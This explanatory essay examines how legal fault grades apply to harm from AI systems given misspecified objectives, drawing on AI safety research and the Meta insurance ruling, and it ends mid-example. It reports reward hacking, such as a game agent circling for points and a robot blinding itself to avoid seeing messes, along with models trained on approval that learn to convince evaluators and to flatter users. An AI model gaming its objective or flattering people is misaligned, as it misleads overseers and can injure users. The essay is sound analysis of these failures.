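# Accident, negligence or intent: assigning fault when an AI system is given the wrong objective

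## What is a misspecified objective, and why is the harm called an accident?

Developers build most modern AI systems by training them. They choose a numerical measure of success, which researchers call an objective or a reward, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the system until it scores well on that measure. The measure stands in for what people want, often poorly. The objective that developers build or train a system to pursue is misspecified when it doesn't match what the system's designers, users or the public wanted from it. A system can score very well on a misspecified objective while hurting people.

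AI safety researchers have usually called harm from a misspecified objective an "accident" because nobody wanted it. Courts and regulators instead ask whether the developer could have foreseen the harm, how much care it took, and what it knew when it released the product. Someone can still be at fault for harm that nobody wanted, and determining fault depends on knowing how an objective goes wrong.

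### Wishes, blueprint and behaviour

In 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, distinguished between a system's ideal, design and revealed specifications, which can differ from one another. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a plain version of the distinction. The ideal objective, or "wishes", describes the good behaviour that the designers have in mind. The design objective, or "blueprint", is their attempt to express those wishes formally, and is what they use to build the system. The revealed objective, or "behaviour", is whatever objective best describes what the system ends up doing. The distinction matters for assigning fault because the blueprint and the behaviour leave records, while the wishes may exist only in people's heads.

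*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software development with AI agents, lists four ways written requirements come to differ from what people want: omission, ambiguity, conflict and change. An instruction to store and return values may leave out that the values should survive a crash. "Prioritize VIP traffic" may mean one thing to the networking team and another to the billing team. People often discover what they want only by using the product. A developer accused of building the wrong thing can therefore sometimes fairly answer that nobody had yet worked out what was wanted.

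### The boat race

The standard example of a misspecified objective comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing web game. In 2016, OpenAI researchers were training agents, programs that learn by trial and error to act in an environment, to play it. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), most people understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course. The researchers used these points as the reward, and wrote that they had assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race.

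In the boat race, the targets reappear after a boat knocks them over, so a boat can keep scoring by staying near them. The trained agent circled in an isolated lagoon and repeatedly hit the same three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The agent closely followed the objective it was given, but that objective already differed from what its designers wanted before training began.

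The specification gap, the point at which the objective and the wanted behaviour diverge, was therefore a human assumption about a game's scoring. Later accounts give that assumption less weight. DeepMind (2020) described the case as a problem of reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent bonuses on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Such bonuses can change which strategy scores best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that each bonus equals the change in some fixed measure of progress. A boat that loops back to where it started would then earn no net bonus. If DeepMind's description is right, a known design rule would have ruled out the loop, though OpenAI had taken its reward from the game and had not designed a bonus of its own.

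The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, classifies the intent in the boat episode as "Unintentional" and lists "AI" as the main cause. The first entry is uncontroversial, but the second leaves out the one human decision involved. OpenAI itself thought a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the boat from going in circles. Because no one was hurt, it hardly matters who should have checked, but a lawyer would start with that question if the same failure occurred in a commercial product.

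Researchers call what the boat did reward hacking, which means that a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) traces this to a flaw in the objective the designer writes down, which allows an easy solution that formally satisfies the objective but defeats its purpose. The paper's example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If its designers reward it for an environment free of messes, it might disable its own vision so that it finds none, or cover the messes with something it cannot see through.

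Amodei and colleagues separate this from negative side effects, where the objective leaves something out. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but a room holds many breakable things, and Amodei and colleagues concede that listing them all may not be feasible. That is a developer's best excuse for omitting a hazard, though it is weaker when the hazard is more obvious.

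An incomplete objective is not necessarily defective. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic AI failures, says that the danger of an omission depends on the task, the environment and the actions open to the system. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that subtle misspecifications can yield unacceptable results if the system optimises rigidly for the literal wording, even when it serves one person with clear and fixed preferences.

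### A chatbot that learns from approval

Many developers refine language models, the programs behind chatbots, using people's judgements. Users or paid raters mark the answers they prefer, and training makes similar answers more likely. The developers want answers that are true and help the person asking, but the objective they give the model is approval. People approve of some answers because they are right and of others because they are confident or flattering, and the training signal does not distinguish between these reasons.

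The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, cites an experiment that showed the gap directly. The evaluators' approval had the same role as the points in the boat race. Systems that received feedback on their answers became better at convincing evaluators that the answers were right, but not at finding the right answer.

There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, describes sycophantic behaviour, in which a system reinforces users' existing beliefs regardless of accuracy, and links it to several severe mental health incidents, including documented deaths. Five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health issue and noted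 a lack of systematic studies. A link does not establish causation, and neither report attributes those incidents to training on approval. The experiment makes the mechanism credible, but a claimant would still have to prove that the mechanism contributed to a particular injury.

It is also harder to say whose wishes count with the chatbot than with the boat. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) lists an individual, a group, a company, a country and all of humanity as candidates. A user may enjoy praise tonight and be worse off for it next month, while the company may mainly want users to come back. If training on approval produces a flattering chatbot that people open every day, the objective has failed the user and perhaps the public, but it has served the company rather well. Whether anyone made a mistake then depends on what the company wanted.

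### Wrong objective, or right objective wrongly learned

A system can learn the wrong goal even when its specified objective is correct, a problem researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated world that earned reward only for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, an expert bot often travelled the correct route, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following, although it lost points for the wrong visits and could observe the loss. In training, "visit the spheres in order" and "follow the bot" had earned equally good scores, so the reward had not distinguished between them.

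In a simpler test from the same paper, agents collected apples and picked up shields to protect themselves from monsters. Some agents trained only on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, they kept gathering shields after the monsters had gone, at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include time without monsters, behaved almost identically to agents trained on 200-step episodes.

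The difference changes what one would ask a developer. If the objective was wrong, one would ask what the person who chose the measure assumed, who checked the choice, and whether a better measure was available. A developer whose objective was right can point to that, but can still be asked whether the system was trained and tested in enough kinds of situations before release, and whether anyone monitored how it behaved in new ones.

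The shield-gathering agents suggest that the remedy is sometimes easy. But Shah and colleagues describe anticipating every relevant kind of variety before release as a core difficulty, and they say that their account cannot be used to predict whether training will produce the intended goal or the unintended one. A developer who varied the training widely and still got the wrong goal can fairly claim to have been unlucky.

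Even people close to a system may be unable to tell whether it was given the wrong objective or learned the right one wrongly. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues speculated that the model had seen few harmful questions in training and had learned from the innocent ones to "provide an informative answer", in which case the objective was right but the model learned it wrongly. But OpenAI had told its raters during training to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, so they may have preferred answers like this one, in which case the objective itself was wrong. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the raters had been inconsistent, some favouring the harmful answer and some not. Shah and colleagues left the matter open.

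*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends that investigators trace a failure to specification, learning, execution or their interaction, rather than automatically blaming the objective. To do this for InstructGPT, they would need the instructions given to raters and the scores the raters actually gave, which a developer has but an injured outsider does not.

### How "accident" became the word

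*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did much to establish the term "accident" for this kind of harm. Public discussion of AI accidents had focused on superintelligent machines with the wrong objective. The paper's six authors, then at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wanted to shift it towards ordinary engineering problems that researchers could test immediately. They also wanted to separate the topic from privacy, security, fairness and military use.

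"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) very broadly defines an accident as a case in which a designer had an objective or task in mind and the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". It also refers to behaviour that "may emerge from poor design" and to developers who "are not careful about the learning process". Poor design and lack of care are close to what lawyers mean by negligence. The definition therefore excludes intended harm but leaves open whether someone should have prevented the unintended harm.

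Amodei and colleagues then sorted accidents by where in the technical process things went wrong. The designer may have written the wrong objective. The designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to consult often, for example because a robot would have to ask staff before throwing away each object. Or the objective may be right but the training data or the model inadequate. This is a sensible way to divide up research problems, but it doesn't cover what anyone knew or when.

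Five years later, Kenton and colleagues wrote of "accidental misspecification" and, in the same paper, of harms "due to a fault made by the system's designers", apparently without seeing a contradiction. Other researchers have been less comfortable with the 2016 scheme, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares some of the scheme's categories with real-world cases.

By 2019, people usually divided AI risks into accidents and misuse, according to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). Misuse is unethical use of AI, most clearly when it is malicious. Accidents are harms from systems that behave in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that both categories cover only the last step in a chain of causes, so they added structural risk, which comes from the incentives and surroundings in which people build and use a technology. They compare it to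 the railways of 1914. On one prominent reading, interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped cause a war, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

The accident view, they observed, directs attention to "the patience, competence or caution of an engineer", which are again matters of care. The structural view concerns the pressure the engineer was under. Pressure from competitors may explain why a company skimped on testing, but it does not excuse the company.

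Current categories are largely similar, with new names. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and warn that the three can overlap. They discuss misspecified goals under malfunctions, as one way people could lose control of an AI system, and emotional dependence on chatbots and related mental health incidents under systemic risks. A chatbot that learned to flatter could therefore fall into both categories. Bengio and colleagues say little about fault, except that it is hard to decide who should be liable when AI agents cause harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, from October 2026, still uses the older word "accidental" for any unintended harm, including harm from a system that carries out its task effectively.

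Bengio and colleagues define malicious use as deliberately using AI to cause harm, and a malfunction as a failure or unexpected behaviour. A company that expects its product to cause an injury, does not want the injury, and releases the product anyway fits neither definition well.

### Four ways to the same injury

Suppose a developer sells a diet-coaching chatbot, trains it on users' ratings, and finds that it has praised a user for fasting until she needed hospital treatment. This is a blameless error if the developer tested the coach as carefully as a reasonable company would, including on people who wanted to lose weight dangerously fast, and the praise appeared only in circumstances no reasonable company would have anticipated. It is negligence if the developer never tested the coach on such people, although any reasonable seller of a diet product would have thought of them. It is recklessness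 if testers had reported the praise for fasting, a fix would have cost little, and managers released the coach without it. It is a deliberate choice if the developer trained the coach to praise fasting on purpose, say because flattered users keep paying. Even then, the injury counts as intended only if the developer wanted it or was substantially certain it would follow.

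## Does calling a harm an accident mean nobody is at fault?

"Accident" can mean a harm that nobody wanted or a harm for which nobody is to blame. If managers released the diet coach despite their testers' reports, they could truthfully say that nobody wanted the user to be hurt, but not that nobody was to blame.

Both senses appear in research on injuries. *Analysis of the Characteristics of Fatal Accidents in the Construction Industry* describes accidents as always unintentional and usually the result of error or chance, and gives a car crash as an example. *Loss of years of healthy life due to road incidents of motorcyclists*, a study from Medellín, Colombia, defines an accident as a chance event arising from circumstances that nobody can foresee or avoid. A fatal crash caused by a driver breaking traffic rules is not an accident under that definition.

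"Accident" can mean a harm nobody wanted or a harm nobody is to blame for. An argument that nobody wanted the harm, so it was an accident, so nobody is at fault, switches from the first meaning to the second. To support that conclusion, a developer would also have to show that it took reasonable care.

Some public-health researchers think this confusion has done damage. According to *The Global Challenge of Child Injury Prevention*, people traditionally saw children's injuries as random events caused by fate or God, and so neglected prevention. The article still calls such injuries "unintentional", so people can stop blaming fate without accusing anyone of wanting a child hurt. *Injuries are not accidents* suggests more cautiously that seeing injuries as accidents may partly explain why prevention ranks low among health priorities. Neglect has many causes, and it is hard to say how much the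 word "accident" contributed.

### Krueger's objection

The AI researcher David Krueger made a similar complaint about AI in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. He was writing about existential risks ("x-risk"), such as human extinction, but his argument applies to smaller harms too.

Krueger expected that, without regulation, people would deploy AI negligently or recklessly, because much of the damage would fall on others. He argued that calling the result an accident absolves the people who built and released the system, when they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. He did not excuse them for having good intentions or for failing to predict exactly how the system would go wrong. But "misuse" does not fit either, since almost nobody wants to destroy the world.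 Krueger thought most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of catastrophe for a large personal benefit. He later added that he objected mainly to treating accident and misuse as the only two options.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, disagreed that an accident had to be nobody's fault. If a driver shuts his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and drives through the front door of an IKEA, people will call it an accident and still blame the driver. President Carter's commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame. When a child says that breaking a vase was an accident, the parents may well agree and still say that the child should have been more careful.

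Rohin Shah, lead author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, thought that calling harm from a product on the market an "accident" invites blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and hold Boeing responsible. "Structural", the description Krueger preferred, sounded to Shah more like saying that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that blaming developers would make people think that more careful developers were the whole solution, when incentives would keep pushing developers towards less caution. Shah agreed that when no one is deploying a technology or product, "accident" does suggest that nobody is to blame.

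Others defended "accident" as a description of what went wrong with the machine. Byrnes needed a name for a disaster that the people who switched on the AI did not want, because newcomers kept assuming that he was talking about villains. If someone tries to become a dictator with AI and loses control of it, Rob Bensinger would still call the result an accident, because what that person wanted no longer affects the outcome. He also thought that a term such as "recklessness risk" would backfire, because researchers who did not feel reckless would conclude that they were not responsible.

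This defence holds as long as "accident" is used as a technical category, but the category cannot also be used to decide who is to blame. In Bensinger's example of the failed dictator, an engineer might reasonably classify the case as an accident, but nobody would call the dictator blameless.

The discussion did not settle what most people take "accident" to imply. Olivier Coutu pointed out that road-safety specialists are abandoning the word because it suggests that nobody is to blame for a crash. Erich Grunewald replied to Krueger that people in aviation use it for losses generally, and that aircraft engineers usually take the risks very seriously. Both sides relied on examples and their own sense of the language. Byrnes eventually conceded that the connotations might vary by region or field, and said he would try to add clarification where needed.

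Byrnes agreed with Krueger that "accident vs misuse" was a poor way to divide existential risks from AI. He imagined two countries using advanced AI systems to win a war and wiping out humanity in the crossfire. On his definitions this was neither an accident nor misuse, because the generals had wanted their systems to fight and neither side was necessarily a bad actor. Krueger answered that it would be odd to say the designers had intended that outcome, and suggested treating intentions as "incomplete specifications". Someone who orders a victory may not specify that people should survive it, much as a robot's designer may not specify that the robot should avoid breaking the vase.

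Krueger's remark that "a known side-effect is not an accident" is right only if an accident has to be blameless. A company may know that its product will cause an injury without wanting it to. It still cannot claim that the injury was a surprise, and its knowledge counts against it whether or not people call the injury an accident.

### "There will always be bugs"

In 1996, before machine learning was common in commercial software, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described a related excuse. Developers may shrug off responsibility for "bugs" by suggesting that software errors are unavoidable. This is one of four barriers to accountability that she identified, and Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) revisit all four in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. The other three are that many people contribute to a system, so responsibility is hard to trace; that people blame the computer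 as if it were a moral actor; and that software companies own their products but disclaim liability for them.

Nissenbaum took her account of blame from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it through a faulty action. People who call bugs inevitable can accept that the programmer caused the harm, but they make the error look like a natural feature of software, so nobody asks whether the programmer did anything wrong.

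Large programs contain errors, but that does not mean nobody could have found a particular error before it hurt someone. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25*, a teaching case from the University of Texas, makes this point about a radiation-therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. According to the case, people used the problem of bugs as a cover for careless programming, a lack of testing and missing safety features.

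Developers of trained systems can likewise point out, correctly, that every objective is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, but this does not excuse missing an obvious hazard. Cooper and colleagues think standards of care can help by providing a baseline for judging when a system has departed from expected behaviour, but they do not think such standards guarantee accountability on their own.

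Nissenbaum was concerned mainly with who must answer for a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability, the legal duty to pay compensation. A developer may owe the public an explanation of a bug even if no court would order the developer to pay.

### A court defines "accident"

Researchers can use "accident" loosely, but a company's insurance cover may depend on what the word means. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, faces thousands of lawsuits in California over harm that its platforms allegedly cause children. They include about 3,400 complaints on behalf of individual children, about 1,700 from school districts and local governments, and claims by 43 states. The claimants generally allege that Meta designed its platforms to maximise engagement by exploiting psychological vulnerabilities,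 and that this led to harms including addiction, depression and self-harm. By their account, the platforms hurt children while achieving the company's objective.

Meta asked its insurers to pay for its defence. The policies covered suits over bodily injury caused by an "occurrence", which both sides took to mean an accident under California law. On 27 February 2026, in *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram, LLC*, Judge Sheldon Rennie of the Delaware Superior Court ruled that the insurers owed Meta no defence, even though Meta needed only to show that a claim might fall within the policy, while the insurers had to prove that it could not.

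California courts define an accident as an "unexpected, unforeseen, or undesigned happening or consequence", but they treat deliberate acts more strictly. Rennie therefore asked whether the complaints alleged anything other than strictly deliberate conduct and, if not, whether they described some "additional, unexpected, independent, and unforeseen happening" that might have caused the damage. The insurers could refuse to defend Meta only if both answers were no, and Rennie found that they were.

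Meta argued that an event is an accident if either the act or its consequences are unintended, and that it had not intended addiction or depression. It added that being aware of a risk differs from knowing that harm is practically certain. Rennie replied that "accident" refers to the act that caused the injury, not to whether anyone intended the injury. Some older California cases had treated unintended harm as enough to make an event an accident, but he held that they were no longer valid precedent after a 2009 decision by the state's supreme court.

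The precedents he cited show how narrow this view of an accident is. In one, a woman had hired contractors to cut down trees on land she wrongly believed was hers. The cutting was deliberate despite her mistake, though a dropped chainsaw might have been an accident. In another, a gun-accessory maker's advertising was deliberate, though a misprint in an advertisement might not have been.

By analogy, a programmer who typed a minus sign instead of a plus in a reward formula might have caused an accident, but a team that carefully chose the wrong measure probably did not. The boat race might also fail the test, because OpenAI's researchers chose the game's points on purpose. To call the result an accident, a court would have to treat the boat's endless circling as an independent and unforeseen event.

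Many of the suits also accused Meta of negligence, but Rennie found that the conduct they alleged consisted only of voluntary business decisions aimed at increasing engagement. In his view, an allegation that Meta "should have known" of the harm suggested a foreseeable risk of something it did deliberately, rather than a slip. He treated the claims that Meta had failed to warn users in much the same way, though less categorically. He said that a failure to warn could potentially support a separate negligence claim, but that Meta had not distinguished it from the design claims.

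At the second step, Meta argued that harmful posts by other people were an unforeseen cause. It relied on a case in which an employee's sexual assault of a minor counted as an accident from the point of view of the employer who had negligently hired him. Rennie thought Meta was more like an opioid distributor in an earlier case, whose drugs had reached users through doctors and pharmacists. Meta had allegedly built its platforms to deliver other people's posts, so it was not by chance that some of those posts were both engaging and harmful.

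Rennie acknowledged a tension in the California cases, which call a company's subjective intent irrelevant yet examine its purpose. He took "purpose" to mean something like an undeniable, high-level motive, such as selling guns or cutting trees. Almost every product has such a purpose, which worries lawyers for policyholders. Malone and O'Neill (2026), in *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend*, argue that unintended results are the core of what insurance covers. They say that an insurer could use the court's reasoning to describe any side effect closely tied to a business goal as the foreseeable outcome of a deliberate plan.

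Malone and O'Neill's firm represents policyholders, but the objection is serious. Meta had cited a 1959 California decision about an unforeseen defect in a product that a company had distributed on purpose. A developer that releases a model with an objective it wrongly believes to be sound is in a similar position. Rennie's analysis does not cover the 1959 decision. Malone and O'Neill also acknowledge that the ruling may prove limited to its unusual facts.

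Other courts will have chances to disagree. Recamara (2026), in *Meta's insurers already won't defend it*, reported in August that the legal theory was spreading well beyond Meta. According to Law360's *Google's Calif. Forum Win Sets Stage For MDL Coverage Fight*, a California state court, not Rennie, will hear Google's dispute over its own insurance for social media suits.

### What an insurance ruling can show about fault

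The Delaware ruling covers only the insurers' duty to defend Meta. Whether they must also pay any damages is a separate question and could require investigating the facts, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026). Rennie compared the complaints with the policies without deciding whether the complaints were true, and wrote that Meta's actual intent "remains fully unresolved".

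Meta asked him to reconsider, partly because a Los Angeles jury had since found it negligent in one of the underlying cases. He refused on 13 May, in the *Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC's Motion for Reargument* (2026). He explained that, under California law, a company can be liable for negligence without having insurance cover for an "accident". He took no position on whether the jury had thought Meta's conduct accidental. He entered a partial final judgment so that Meta could appeal. On 11 June, Meta asked the Delaware Supreme Court to review the ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026).

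The jury's verdict and Rennie's ruling are compatible because a company can be deliberate in pursuing one outcome and negligent about injuries it does not want. Meta allegedly chose its features on purpose, and the law firm Carlton Fields observes in *No Accident, No Duty to Defend* that the outcome Meta allegedly intended was more engagement by young people. In tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, courts consider whether a company took care to avoid injuries. The insurance ruling is therefore poor evidence that Meta was at fault, and no evidence that it meant to hurt anyone. But on one trial judge's reading of California law, a company cannot turn a deliberate design choice into an accident by saying it meant no harm.

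The ruling also creates a difficulty for people who sue. Alleging that a company deliberately designed a harmful feature may strengthen their case for punitive damages, which courts award to punish and deter, but it may also give the company's insurer a reason not to pay. This matters more when the defendant is a small AI developer with few assets besides its insurance than when it is as rich as Meta.

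## How does the law grade fault, from blameless error to intent?

American law grades fault by whether people wanted a harm, knew it would happen or ignored the risk of it, and higher grades bring heavier consequences. A company that was merely careless usually owes compensation. If it knew of a serious risk and took it anyway, it may also owe punitive damages, and its managers may have committed a crime.

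The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, wrote the standard definitions. Its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm* summarises tort law, and its *Model Penal Code* is a template for criminal statutes. Neither has legal force until a court or legislature adopts it, but both have been very influential. Antill's *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability* describes the Code's grading scheme as dominant in American criminal law.

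### Negligence, recklessness and intent in tort law

Under section 3 of the Restatement, people act negligently if they do not exercise reasonable care under all the circumstances. The main factors are the foreseeable likelihood and severity of the harm and the burden of preventing it. The developer of a product with the wrong objective can be negligent without having wanted the harm or known about it, if a reasonable developer would have done more. A developer that took reasonable care is not negligent, however badly its objective turned out. The Restatement does not define blameless error separately, so an error is treated as blameless when a claimant cannot prove negligence or anything worse.

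Section 2 sets two conditions for recklessness. The person must know of the risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to someone else in the same situation. The burden of taking the precaution must also be so small compared with the risk that failing to take it demonstrates indifference. A developer can meet both conditions while hoping that nobody gets hurt.

Under section 1, as reproduced in a torts casebook from the non-profit legal education publisher CALI, a person intends a consequence by acting "with the purpose of producing that consequence" or "knowing that the consequence is substantially certain to result". A developer can therefore intend a harm it regrets, if it acts knowing that the harm is substantially certain.

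Intent always concerns a particular consequence, so saying that a company "acted intentionally" means little unless we say what it intended. As CALI explains, most intentional torts do not require intent to cause the harm that resulted. Someone who deliberately slaps another person can commit battery without wanting to leave a bruise. Similarly, Meta allegedly wanted extra engagement, which is a consequence but not an injury.

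Proof of intent may not be enough either. Under the Restatement's general rule, anyone who intentionally causes physical harm is subject to liability for it, but according to teaching materials from Cooley Law School, states also require claimants to prove the other elements of a particular tort. Battery, for example, requires contact. A chatbot that talks someone into starving herself has not touched her, so a claimant might struggle to establish battery even with proof that the developer wanted her hurt.

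### The criminal grades

The Model Penal Code's definitions are mainly for legislatures, according to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*. They were meant to replace words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning, with four terms, listed here from most to least culpable: purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently.

Section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code* defines four levels of fault. People cause a result purposely if causing it is their "conscious object", and knowingly if they are aware that their conduct is "practically certain" to cause it. They are reckless if they consciously disregard "a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and negligent if they should be aware of such a risk but are not. Tort law treats both purpose and knowledge as intent.

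Criminal negligence is harder to prove than negligence in tort, because the failure to notice the risk must be a "gross deviation" from reasonable care. A developer that skipped one sensible test might owe compensation without being criminally negligent. When a statute does not name a mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness, except for minor offences and statutes plainly meant to punish people regardless of fault.

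The word "unjustifiable" leaves room for dangerous but worthwhile activities. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains a state law modelled on the Code, quotes the Code's reporter on a surgeon who performs an operation that will probably kill the patient. The surgeon isn't reckless if the patient has no safer option. By the same reasoning, a developer who knows that a diagnostic model will sometimes be wrong isn't reckless for that reason alone if patients would do worse without the model. The commentary acknowledges that the risks a person may not ignore can't be defined precisely.

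### One product and six states of knowledge

The diet-coaching chatbot shows how much the grade of fault depends on knowledge alone. Suppose its developer ran the usual tests. A user who has stopped eating asks whether she should carry on, and the chatbot praises her willpower. She collapses and needs hospital treatment. In an afternoon, an engineer could have switched on a filter to block such praise, but nobody did. These facts stay the same in each version below.

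In the first version, the tests found nothing, and the team had no reason to expect that people who were starving themselves would use the product. This is blameless error, so she gets no compensation under the law of negligence.

In the second version, the team knew from its sign-up forms that some customers had set themselves dangerously low target weights. No one on the team considered that the coach might encourage them to pursue those targets. A reasonable team would have thought of it and checked, so the developer was negligent and owes her compensation.

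In the third version, the manager had read a tester's report with transcripts of the coach congratulating an underweight user on her third day without food. He took this for a problem of tone and put it at the bottom of the list. Under the Restatement he would probably count as reckless, because he knew facts that would have made the danger obvious to anyone else in his job, and adding the filter would have been little burden. Under the *Model Penal Code* he was at most negligent, because he never consciously disregarded the risk.

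In the fourth version, he read the same report, realised that someone could end up in hospital, and left the filter off because he expected it to annoy paying customers. He was reckless under both definitions.

In the fifth version, the support desk had also forwarded him a message from this user saying that her doctor had told her she would collapse if she fasted for another day. The manager could see that the coach was about to tell her to keep fasting. He didn't want her to be hurt, but he was practically certain that she would be. In tort law he intended the harm, and in criminal law he caused it knowingly. He acted purposely only in the sixth version, in which he had a grudge against her and hoped she would collapse.

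If she had died, the last two versions would generally be murder under the Code, and the fourth would be manslaughter. The third might be negligent homicide if a jury found his failure to see the danger gross enough. The software, the objective and the injury are the same in every version, so an engineer who examined only the chatbot could not tell which version had occurred.

The story is simpler than most real cases because one manager knows everything. In a real company, the tester, the support agent and the manager may each know only part of it.

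### Conscious disregard and punitive damages

Punitive damages usually require something close to the manager's state of mind in the fourth version. California, where many technology companies have their headquarters, allows them for "oppression, fraud, or malice" under section 3294 of its Civil Code. Malice covers conduct that the defendant intends to cause injury, but also "despicable conduct" that the defendant carries on "with a willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others", so claimants do not have to show that anyone meant to hurt them.

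In *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979), a case about a drunk driver, California's Supreme Court explained that conscious disregard requires a defendant to have been aware of the probable dangerous consequences of his conduct and to have wilfully and deliberately failed to avoid them. Legislators later made the test stricter by adding the word "despicable" and requiring clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities needed for compensation.

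When the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must also have had the guilty state of mind, or have authorised or ratified the conduct. If the tester saw the danger but the senior people did not, the company may owe only compensation.

The manager who mistook the danger for a problem of tone may be reckless by the Restatement's definition. But punitive damages usually require conscious disregard of the danger, and by his own account he didn't recognize it. Jurors don't have to believe him, and may infer from the transcripts that he must have understood. Managers who suspect a danger and avoid confirming it raise a separate problem, wilful blindness.

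Misleading the public can also lead to punitive damages. Section 3294 defines fraud to include deliberately concealing an important fact in order to cause injury or deprive someone of property or legal rights. A developer that read the tester's report and then advertised the coach as safe for people with eating disorders might face such a claim, regardless of how likely it thought injury was.

### When a company is sure that someone will be hurt

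These grades suit decisions about a few people but are awkward to apply to a product with hundreds of millions of users. Suppose that a chatbot seriously injures one user in ten million. A company with a million users would expect 0.1 injuries and have about a 10 percent chance of causing any. A company with 800 million users would expect 80 injuries. If the injuries are independent, its chance of causing none is about *e*⁻⁸⁰, effectively zero. Someone at the larger company who knew the injury rate would be practically certain that the product would hurt people.

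On a literal reading of section 1, the larger company intends those injuries. The Restatement's official comments prevent this result by limiting substantial certainty to cases in which the defendant knows the conduct will harm a particular victim, or someone within a small class of potential victims in a localised area. A company that builds a skyscraper can predict some workers will be injured, a railway can predict deaths over the years, and a knife manufacturer knows customers will cut themselves. According to the comments, none of them intends the harm. The fifth version of the diet coach is different because the manager knew which woman would collapse.

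The law professor Kenneth Simons examined this limit in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). He distinguished statistical knowledge, knowing that an activity will hurt someone, from knowing that an act will hurt a particular person. He thought that people who act on statistical knowledge are usually much less culpable, but that it is surprisingly hard to explain why. In *Against the Odds* (2021), Helmreich and Pritchard credit him with showing that these injurers are hard to distinguish ethically from people who knowingly harm individuals, even if the law is right to treat them differently.

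The victims' anonymity is one possible reason, but a weak one on its own. Suppose a man gets rid of an unlabelled bottle of poison by leaving it on a supermarket's drinks shelf. He has no wish to hurt anyone and no idea who will buy it, but he is certain somebody will drink it. Most people would think him about as bad as if he knew the customer's name. He differs from the railway because leaving the bottle there achieves nothing worthwhile and he could easily put it somewhere else.

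That suggests a better reason: builders and railways do useful things that nobody can do without some injuries. The *Model Penal Code* supports this reading. Its definition of recklessness requires an unjustifiable risk, while its definition of knowledge leaves justification to separate defences. If courts treated every statistical certainty as intent, they would have less opportunity to consider whether the benefits of running trains justified the injuries. But this reason protects only activities that are worth their risks, so it doesn't help a company that could have removed a hazard cheaply, or whose hazardous feature was of little use to anyone.

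Another reason is that near-certainty arising only from a large number of users is poor evidence of a worse state of mind. Suppose 800 separate companies each offered the same chatbot to a million people. Together they would still injure about 80 people, but none of the companies would be close to certain of injuring anyone. It would be strange to call one large company an intentional wrongdoer and the 800 small ones merely unlucky when they had all behaved the same way.

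### Low odds do not prove care

The philosophers Helmreich and Pritchard argue that a low probability of injury is also poor evidence of care. In an example loosely inspired by the Ford Pinto fuel tank case, they imagine two bus companies whose brakes fail in a rare combination of temperature, air pressure and humidity, which affects at most one ride in 10,000 in a given year. Safer brakes would cost so much that neither company is negligent under the usual test, which compares the cost of a precaution with the probability and severity of the harm.

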